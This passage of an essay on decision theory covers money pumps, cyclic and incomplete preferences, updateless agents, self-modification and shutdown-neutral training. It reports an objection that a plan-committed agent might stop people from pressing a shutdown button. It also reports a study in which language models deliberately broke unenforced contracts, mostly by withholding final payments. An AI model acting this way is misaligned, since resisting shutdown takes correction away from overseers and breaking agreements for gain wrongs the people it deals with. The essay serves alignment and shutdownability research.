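In the last row, the first term compares C with A⁻, the second B with C, and the third B with A⁻. The policy beats all three alternatives, so the agent refuses A⁻ if that offer ever comes. The same policy wins whenever the probability of the full series is above zero and below one half. (Above one half, every policy loses to some other, and the agent has to draw lots or use another rule.)

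If the agent gives the offer of A⁻ a probability of exactly zero, it is certain that all three policies that accept C lead to C. The policies tie, so the agent has no reason to pick one that refuses A⁻. A probability of one in a million would have been enough to break the tie. To be safe, the agent therefore needs a prior that gives some probability to every series of offers an exploiter might use.

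The agent also needs to remember what it has held. Suppose two agents hold B, and someone offers each of them A⁻. One started with A, so by accepting it would be paying to get back what it had. The other started with B and would get something it likes better. A policy whose only inputs are the current item and offer has to treat both agents alike. Demski and colleagues avoid this by counting an agent's stored memories as part of its observation.

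*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes separability as having no memory. More precisely, an agent that satisfies separability may remember the past, but it can't let the past affect how it ranks its remaining options. An updateless agent has to remember the past and let it affect that ranking.

An agent with a memory can protect itself without foresight by refusing anything it likes less than something it has given up. In the surprise version of the standard pump, it swaps A for C and then refuses B, because it has given up A and prefers A to B. It ends with C and pays nothing, but it has acted against its preference for B over C. Petersen proposes a similar rule, called Global-DSM, for agents that have incomplete preferences and discover new options along the way. Under this rule, an agent never picks an option if it knew it could have had something better before.

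### Too many policies to search

Suppose an agent makes ten observations, each with two possible values, and then chooses between two actions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible strings of observations. A policy picks one of the two actions for each string, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. An eleventh observation would square that number. If the agent also chooses between two actions after each of the first nine observations, a policy must cover 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 situations, and the number of policies has 616 digits.

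UDT1.1 computes an expected utility for every policy, which no computer could do here. Jaffray's argument shows that in ordinary problems, an agent with coherent preferences can find the best action for each string separately, which takes only 1,024 comparisons. But this shortcut fails when choosing a whole policy makes a difference.

Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, tries to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. Diffractor points out that an environment can react to the agent's whole policy, and that fully describing such an environment takes about as many numbers as there are policies.

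The agent's own calculations create another difficulty. Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent can decide beforehand how to respond to it, as it can with a trader's offer. But to choose a good response, the agent has to estimate things like the expected utility of accepting, and those estimates affect its choice although it never planned how to react to them. It could add them to the policy's inputs, but filling in the larger table would take more calculations, with more results that the agent had not planned for.

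Diffractor's algorithm chooses an action when an observation arrives, using whatever the agent has worked out by then, rather than writing out the whole policy in advance. It also counts the action's effects on other branches. The algorithm is meant to ensure that the agent never does worse by thinking than it would have done by fixing its response beforehand. Diffractor proves a result of this kind but finds the required assumptions uncomfortably strong. The method also relies on expected utilities, so it gives no guidance to an agent with cyclic preferences.

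A simpler approach is to keep improving the policy while acting and always follow the best one found so far. This can recreate the pump for an agent with cyclic preferences. In the standard pump, the agent might start with the policy that ends with C. While considering the second offer, it finds that it prefers the policy ending with B, and while considering the third, it finds that it prefers the policy ending with A⁻ to that one. Each new policy begins with the trades the agent has already made, so it can switch both times, and it ends up paying.

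### When the agent fixes its policy

A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* disliked resolute choice because it needs a special time at which the agent fixes its strategy. That time is obvious in a puzzle that begins with the first offer, but usually not for a real agent, which has already been making choices when the offer arrives.

Whether the agent pays can depend on when it learns of the offers. With the uncovered-choice rule, an agent that sees the whole standard pump at the start rejects A⁻, because A beats A⁻ and also beats B, the only option A⁻ beats. Suppose instead that it learns of the other two offers only after it has swapped A for C. It now chooses among C, B and A⁻. Only C beats A⁻, but C doesn't cover A⁻ because A⁻ beats B and C doesn't. The agent may therefore plan to end with A⁻ and resolutely carry out that plan.

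UDT avoids this by going back to the agent's prior, but how far back it should go is disputed. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, an essay from 2025, reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about this. On the strongest view, the agent should keep the commitments it would have made at the earliest possible point, even before it existed, since others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to build it. At that point, it would have known nothing about the universe except what it could work out by reason alone.

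The main worry in the essay is that such an agent might never recover from a mistaken prior. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent starts out certain that Omega's coins are fair when in fact they nearly always land tails. A UDT agent pays $100 after every toss that lands tails, however many it has seen. An updating agent that started with the same false belief would refuse each time, because it cares only about the actual result. A UDT agent can respond to evidence, but only in ways that are best according to its prior, and it still gives the branches ruled out by the evidence their original weight.

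According to the essay, Dai's version of UDT makes this worse because it also keeps earlier beliefs about mathematics. An agent could then follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation. The essay's author would not build a robot that way, but accepts that someone might construct a prior that makes almost every commitment look bad until the agent becomes smart.

The essay proposes instead that the agent use everything it knows now to choose a policy for the future. This is called "Son of EDT" because it applies evidential decision theory (EDT) to the choice of a policy. It is closer to resolute choice than to UDT, since the agent actually makes a commitment at a particular time. An agent following Son of EDT should do well in problems like Newcomb's if it foresaw them. It would presumably not pay in Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, where it learns of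 the offer only after the toss. The essay concedes that Son of EDT would have many of the same problems as UDT if the agent could modify itself from the moment of its creation, when it still knew almost nothing.

### Possibilities missing from the prior

An agent can't assign a prior probability to something it has never thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this problem with a game of Chicken. A predictor decides first whether to dare or swerve, and Alice responds. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. He will dare only if he predicts that she would swerve in response, so her best policy is to dare whatever he does.

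Alice adopts that policy, and the predictor dares anyway. She had not considered until now that some predictors might be crazy and always dare. A closed-minded agent keeps to its policy regardless. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of this possibility, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, a policy of always daring is worth −10p to Alice and swerving in response is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is above 10%. The predictor's daring only prompts her to revise her prior. She doesn't treat it as evidence that he is crazy, which would be updating.

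But a normal predictor who foresees this can dare in order to put the thought in her head. She then swerves and gets −1, when she could have got 0 by being closed-minded. Macé and colleagues call this exploitation, and they show that an agent whose awareness can grow can't always both avoid it and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They would rather the agent follow that policy, even though others will sometimes exploit it. Alice's preferences are coherent throughout, so this kind of exploitation doesn't count against them.

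Her decision depends on p, and there is no agreed way to set it. Epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence, but Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, says they have no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities. One popular proposal keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses unchanged, but it doesn't say how probable the new hypothesis should be.

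Game theorists often replace a game tree with a table of complete strategies, much as UDT replaces it with a set of policies, and they face a related difficulty when players are unaware of some possibilities. Meier and Schipper show in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (2011, last revised April 2026) that one standard way of eliminating bad strategies still depends on the tree in such games. A player's observations then determine both which trees she can conceive of and where she might be in them.

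Cyclic preferences also complicate the open-minded approach. Macé and colleagues have the agent pick the best policy among those that match what it has already done. In the surprise version of the standard pump, only B and A⁻ are still possible when the third offer arrives, and the agent pays because it prefers A⁻. To keep its money, it would have to apply the uncovered-choice rule to all four results first, including the A it has lost, and then choose from the permitted results it can still reach. It would then keep B. With coherent preferences, the order of these steps doesn't matter, because the best remaining policy is the same either way.

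### Deciding what to learn from

Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), thinks these difficulties reflect a basic trade-off. Information helps an agent act well, but if its actions depend on what others do, others can use this to influence it. In Chicken, a player who waits to see what the other player does, and swerves if the other dares, gives the other a reason to dare. The first player could avoid this by committing early to dare, but if both players reason this way, they crash. Even thinking about the other player gives an agent information that might weaken its position, so it may feel pressure to commit before it has thought much.

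Many theories fall between complete updating and complete updatelessness. In each, the agent updates on some kinds of information and ignores others. Soto notes that these theories don't form a single scale, and thinks there is no general rule for choosing among them. Whether a given fact is worth responding to depends on the agent's prior.

Yudkowsky replied that learning means responding to new information as your past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent never needs to fear information or stay ignorant. Soto agreed that such an agent can take in any information, but said the trade-off is about which information its actions should depend on, which the agent has to decide from its prior.

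Yudkowsky is right about an agent that already has a complete policy, since its policy can be to ignore harmful information. But a real agent has to find its policy by thinking, and as Diffractor's distinction shows, the results of that thinking influence the agent before it has a policy for handling them. Soto's problem therefore remains for agents with limited computing power.

### Are small decision trees too simple?

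Wentworth, objecting to Thornley's Caprice rule, doubts that we can learn much about real environments from small decision trees. In the pizza example, an agent offered anchovy for mushroom may not know whether it will later be able to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth suspects that small trees implicitly assign zero probability to many trades that could happen in a larger world.

Thornley replied that the agent can treat the uncertain trade as a lottery. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of being able to get pepperoni later, and would accept it. Taking the anchovy now then gives it an even chance of ending up with pepperoni or anchovy. Using the two subagents' earlier utilities, the first values this lottery at ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 and the second at ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. Both value mushroom at 1, so the lottery is at least as good for both and better for one, and the agent accepts the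 anchovy. If the chance of pepperoni were only 40%, the second subagent would value the lottery at 0.8, and the agent would have no preference between the lottery and mushroom.

Thornley thinks the same method works for trees of any size. Petersen made a similar point about his own theorem, which applies to finite trees of any size or complexity. This answers the objection that the results hold only in toy examples, but it doesn't show that an agent could do the calculations in a large tree.

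Wentworth's remark about zero probabilities matters more for cyclic preferences than for incomplete ones. An agent with incomplete preferences that assigns zero probability to the pepperoni offer may miss a better pizza, as the indifferent pizza eater did. If an agent with cyclic preferences rules out the later offers in the same way, it may pay for a series of trades that returns it to what it started with, unless it remembers what it has given up.

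## Whether an AI system would keep its incoherent preferences

Suppose a designer gives an AI system cyclic or incomplete preferences and a policy that protects it from exploitation. Keeping those preferences could mean that the system still has them, that they still affect what it does, or that it would leave them unchanged if it could rewrite itself.

An AI system can keep incoherent preferences without showing them in its behavior. An agent with cyclic preferences that refuses all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump still prefers C to A, and it would take C if those were its only options. But an agent that ranked A above B and B above C would refuse the same three offers. If the system only ever meets decision trees like this one, it keeps its preference for C over A, but that preference never affects its choices.

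### Can one utility function describe the agent?

Thornley argued that no single utility function fits an agent that chooses B over A⁻ inside the standard money pump and A⁻ over B outside it. The defender of updateless choice replied that a utility maximizer could have produced any single run through the pump. If the agent kept A, for example, its choices fit any utility function that ranks A highest.

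The two sides mean different things by coherence. The defender asks whether some utility function fits what the agent did in one decision tree, while Thornley asks whether a single function fits what it would do in all of them. If we assume that the agent prefers A to A⁻, it fails the defender's test when it ends with A⁻ after it could have kept A. Passing shows little more than that the agent didn't give up A for A⁻ in that tree. This is enough to avoid being money-pumped there, but predicting what the agent will do in the next tree requires Thornley's test.

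Thornley also insists on describing the outcomes in the same way throughout. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) shows why. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. We can still describe them as maximizing utility if we let the value of each item depend on the time. For example, they might like bananas best at first, then carrots, then apples. With that much freedom, every possible sequence of actions maximizes some utility function, including the actions of someone who has just been money-pumped.

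A similar dispute arose over incomplete preferences. One of Petersen's readers asked why anyone should build an agent with gaps in its preferences if an agent with complete preferences could have produced the same behavior. Thornley replied that some patterns of behavior require a gap. Suppose a system will pay three cents to get B⁺ instead of B, but won't pay one cent to get B⁺ instead of A, or A instead of B. If we measure utility in cents, the first choice requires U(B⁺) to be at least 3 above U(B). But U(B⁺) is at most 1 above U(A), which is at most 1 above U(B), so U(B⁺) can be at most 2 above U(B), and no utility function fits all three choices. Thornley wants AI systems to have this pattern, with A and B standing for different shutdown times.

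### Does competence require coherence?

Bales rejects a common argument for expecting advanced AI systems to maximize expected utility. The argument is that developers will work hard to make these systems competent, that an easily exploited system is not very competent, and that a system that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to exploitation.

Nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate the continuity axiom. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of something terrible, and also a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk. This may be unwise, but each payment reduces the agent's risk.

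Competent decision makers can also have exploitable preferences. Companies face strong competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Bales offers this only as suggestive evidence, but it shows that a cycle can survive in a competitive environment if exploiting it is difficult or if the procedure that causes it has other advantages.

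Bales thinks coherent preferences may give AI systems only limited protection from exploitation. To run a money pump, an exploiter would need to know the system's preferences and have the right goods to trade, and an exploiter who can't run one can still lie, make threats or profit from better information. Making preferences coherent also takes effort that developers could spend on other abilities, and maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable in a detailed model of the world. Bales therefore expects only that development will push AI systems some way toward maximizing expected utility, mainly in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximize expected utility but also doubts that optimization would make them do so.

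Policy choice strengthens Bales's case. A system that loses money to exploiters can change how it chooses instead of what it prefers, and once it stops losing money, it is no longer under pressure to change its preferences. Bales suspects, contrary to Thornley, that an exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict behavior, but he doesn't develop the point. Petersen's theorem counts against this suspicion, because an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) keeps its incomplete preferences and still avoids exploitation.

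### Rewriting a cycle

One of the drawbacks Bales describes arises when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it may pay to get A when it could have had C for free. The original system prefers C to A, so from its point of view the successor has paid to make things worse.

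The same reasoning applies to a system that can rewrite itself. Suppose a sophisticated agent can change its preferences just before the Upfront Money Pump. If it keeps its current preferences, it will buy A⁻. If it adopts transitive preferences with A at the top, it will refuse every offer and keep A. It could also put B or C at the top and end with that. So it can end with A⁻, A, B or C, the same outcomes it could reach by choosing among policies. For each of these outcomes, it again prefers another.

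The agent therefore needs something like the uncovered-choice rule even to decide which preferences to adopt. If it has such a rule and can keep to a policy, it doesn't need to rewrite its preferences, because a policy can already get it A, B or C. A policy also lets it choose differently in other decision trees. An agent that permanently ranks A first will choose A over C whenever both are available, whereas the original agent could keep A in this money pump and still take C when A and C are the only options.

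### Which updateless agents would keep their design

Demski and colleagues, who study self-modification formally, say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent isn't motivated to change it. Causal decision theory doesn't tile, for instance, because an agent that follows it and expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather become an agent that takes one box.

In their model, some actions modify the agent by fixing how it will respond to certain observations. For every policy π that includes such actions, there is another policy, eff(π), that looks the same from the outside but modifies nothing. If π has a robot change its own circuits with a soldering iron, eff(π) has it pretend to use the iron and then behave as the modified robot would have behaved. They assume that the world is fair, in the sense that an agent's success depends only on its outward behavior:

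EU(π) = EU(eff(π)).

UDT1.1 chooses among whole policies, so an agent using it can achieve without self-modification whatever it could achieve by modifying itself. It therefore never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification.

Demski and colleagues state this result for agents that maximize expected utility, but the argument would also work for an agent with cyclic preferences. It requires only that the agent treat policies alike when they produce the same outward behavior. An agent that applies the uncovered-choice rule to the outcomes of its policies does this, so it has no reason to rewrite itself either.

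An agent that has no reason to change its incoherent preferences doesn't necessarily have a reason to keep them. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent could delete its preference for C over A, refuse all three offers and still keep A. If deleting the preference freed useful memory, the agent would delete it, unless it expected to need the preference in another decision tree. Even then, it could keep a list of the right responses and delete the preferences that produced the list. Its choices would still show a cycle across different trees, but it would no longer consult any preferences to make them.

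The fairness assumption can also fail. For example, a trading partner might read the agent's code and deal only with agents whose stored preferences are transitive. The agent would then do better by making its preferences transitive, even if its behavior stayed the same.

Demski and colleagues find their result for UDT1.1 unsatisfying for another reason. An agent that picks its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later version of itself, whereas a realistic agent has to do some of its thinking later and can't predict all of the results. So they turn to Dai's original version, UDT1, which considers one response at a time.

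A UDT1 agent sometimes has a reason to change its decision theory. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green twice, $5 if it presses red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, then pressing red is worth $5q and pressing green is worth $10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above two thirds. An agent that expects red at both presses can therefore end up with $5 instead of $10, and it would gain by becoming a UDT1.1 agent.

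Ruling out this kind of coordination failure by assumption gives a similar result for UDT1, but then the agent trusts itself only because the assumption guarantees that its choices fit together. A more informative theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure without knowing which actions it will take. It assumes that

- each self-modification fixes one response and can't trigger further modifications
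- fixing a response in this way is worth exactly as much as already being disposed to give it
- the agent knows that it will choose by UDT1
- the best response considered by itself is also part of the best pair of responses
- the agent doesn't underestimate how well its later choice will turn out.

Demski and colleagues think the last assumption is too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They have only conjectures about agents with limited computing power, whose earliest beliefs may be close to arbitrary.

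These theorems are about agents that are already updateless and don't show that other agents would become so. Garrabrant thinks systems that understand and can easily modify themselves might quickly become stable in this sense, and therefore updateless, though probably not before people have lost control of them. He thinks the usual arguments that such systems would develop a utility function support updatelessness just as well. If so, the systems might never develop one. This is a conjecture, but it fits the pump above, where the sophisticated agent, unlike the updateless one, has a reason to change how it chooses.

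### Would an agent fill its gaps in advance?

An agent with incomplete preferences might seem to have a better reason to rewrite them. Suppose such an agent faces the sweetened pump, where it can swap A for B and then B for A⁺, and tosses a fair coin at both nodes. One critic of incomplete preferences argued that it would pay to rewrite itself beforehand, so that it always accepts B and then swaps it for A⁺ three times in four:

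| Design | Chance of A | Chance of A⁺ | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at each node | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Rewritten | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The new design turns every chance of A into a chance of A⁺ and leaves the chance of B alone, so all the agent's utility functions rank it higher. (The critic first proposed a design with an even chance of A⁺ and B. This would have moved some of the probability from A to B, which the agent doesn't regard as an improvement.)

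The critic later withdrew the argument as an objection to the Caprice rule, because an agent that follows the rule never settles for A when it can get A⁺. The argument still applies to an agent that tosses coins, but it doesn't show that this agent should complete its preferences. The rewritten agent chooses between A⁺ and B at random, as an agent with no preference between them might. It has a better policy in this tree, but its preferences can stay incomplete.

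### Does repeated choice fill the gaps anyway?

Even if an agent never rewrites its preferences, its earlier choices could gradually restrict its later ones until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling and studies how far it can go under DSM.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows the whole decision tree. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but only because it has already made an arbitrary choice. If someone offered it a fresh choice tomorrow, it might go for the water.

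Trammelling can occur when an agent receives an unexpected offer. Suppose an agent chooses a wedding album over a Fabergé egg, with no preference between them, and someone then unexpectedly offers to trade it the egg for the album plus a dollar. Under Petersen's rule for surprises, the agent keeps the album, because it could have had the egg without paying the dollar. It now reliably chooses the album over the egg with a dollar lost, although it has no preference between those two options either.

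Petersen proves a limit on this effect. Suppose we can sort all outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but no two from different classes. If its preferences are transitive and the tree has no chance events, then its choice among the best outcomes of the different classes remains arbitrary, however many surprises it meets. In the example, the agent rules out the soured egg but can still choose either the original egg or the album. If a surprise brings no new outcomes, the agent's choices don't narrow at all.

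Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule just moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start. The agent picks a plan at time zero and then acts as though it had complete preferences that favor that plan. If the plan involves someone pressing a shutdown button, the agent might make sure the button is pressed, and if it involves nobody pressing the button, the agent might stop people from pressing it. Wentworth cares about how the agent behaves, so it is little reassurance that the agent could equally well have picked another plan.

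The mule example shows where this objection applies. Under DSM, the mule may change its mind halfway to the hay if turning back takes no extra walking. If it does, the mule has to carry on, because it could have reached the water without that effort. If a farmer unexpectedly threatens to replace the hay with water unless the mule pays, the mule doesn't pay, because hay at a price is worse than the free hay it could have had before. But if the mule knew about the threat from the start, free hay was never available, and since it has no preference between water and hay at a price, it may plan to pay.

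Wentworth is therefore right that DSM alone doesn't stop an agent from spending resources to protect its plan, and Petersen agrees that making an agent safe to shut down takes more than his rule. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) state a condition that would rule out such spending. If an agent has no preference between two lotteries, it prefers not to spend resources shifting probability from one to the other. A mule that met this condition would accept the water. They argue that advanced agents will probably meet it, because choosing at random between two options and then spending resources to change the odds would be self-defeating, but they call this argument somewhat speculative.

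### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues also tested whether they could train an agent to have a gap in its preferences. They count an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses that option, and as having no preference if it chooses at random. They wanted an agent that chooses randomly between earlier and later shutdown but reliably does as well as it can for any given shutdown time.

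The agents moved around small grids, collecting coins of different values. In the main example, a run ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The agent could reach the most valuable coin only on a longer run, so an ordinary agent had good reason to press the button.

Thornley and colleagues grouped the runs into batches of 64 and reduced the reward for run lengths that an agent had already chosen often. In run i of a batch, a coin of value c earned

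λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs in the batch with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most that the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and λ was 0.9. Suppose an agent has chosen the long run seven times out of ten. An even split would have been five, so another long run earns only 0.9² = 0.81 of the usual reward, while a short run earns 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 times as much. The agent can't tell which run of the batch it is in, so it can't simply alternate. It does best by choosing each length half the time.

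They trained ten agents this way and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 2,048 batches:

| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| New reward | 0.9945 | 0.900 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. It is 1 if the agent splits evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always picks the same one. A score of 0.9945 corresponds to a split of about 54 to 46, and 0.199 to about 97 to 3. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose. The agents with the new reward were almost as useful as the others and learned to collect coins about as quickly.

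In a further experiment, Thornley and colleagues made one run length more rewarding than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the coin on one side was worth anything from a tenth to ten times as much as the coin on the other. But they trained new agents for each coin value, so the experiment doesn't show that any one agent would pass the souring test for incomplete preferences, in which the agent must still have no preference after one option gets slightly better or worse.

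These agents were lookup tables, not neural networks, and their actions in the grids had deterministic effects. They never faced a series of trades, and they had no chance to give something up for a different shutdown time or to modify themselves. The experiment shows that training can produce random choice where a designer wants it, but it doesn't test whether the preferential gap behind that choice would withstand a money pump or last in a more capable system.

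### Language models that break contracts

Resolute choice also requires a system to carry out its plans. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tested something close to this with three language models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol). In the main setting, a customer and a caterer have an eleven-week contract that alternates between payments and deliveries. Ingredient prices can change, food can spoil and supplies can go missing. Nothing enforces the contract, so either side can break it.

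To measure compliance, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with programmed partners. One kind of partner kept to the contract until it detected a violation, then stopped dealing. Against this partner, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of its games as the customer, typically by withholding the last payment after it had received all the food. This earned it an average of 366, compared with 344 for a programmed customer that complied. As the caterer, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. The programmed caterer did so in 3%, when it couldn't meet the terms.

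The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain these results. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classified 94% of violations by customers and 56% of those by caterers as deliberate. When the prompt told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the share of games with a violation fell to between 3% and 13%. The models also earned less, especially as caterers.

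The last payment has the same structure as Gauthier's example of the neighbor's lawn. The customer has already received the benefit, and keeping the agreement only costs money. Citing McClennen and Gauthier, Sajja and colleagues argue that a resolute agent can rationally commit to complying because others will then agree to deal with it. They illustrate the argument in an appendix and describe the models as breaking contracts when convenient "instead of resolutely following through".

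The experiment doesn't fully support that description. The models received these contracts ready-made, so they had not adopted them as their own plans. If a model intended from the first week to withhold the last payment, it carried out its plan by withholding it. The programmed partners also couldn't predict what the models would do, so a disposition to pay at the end earned a model nothing extra. To test resolute choice, an experimenter would have to let a model choose a plan and then offer it something it prefers to carrying out that plan.

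The experiment doesn't test incoherent preferences either. The models were prompted to maximize a payoff equal to money plus, for the customer, the value of the food. A model with that aim has a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, so its willingness to break a contract isn't evidence of how it would handle a cycle or a gap in its preferences.
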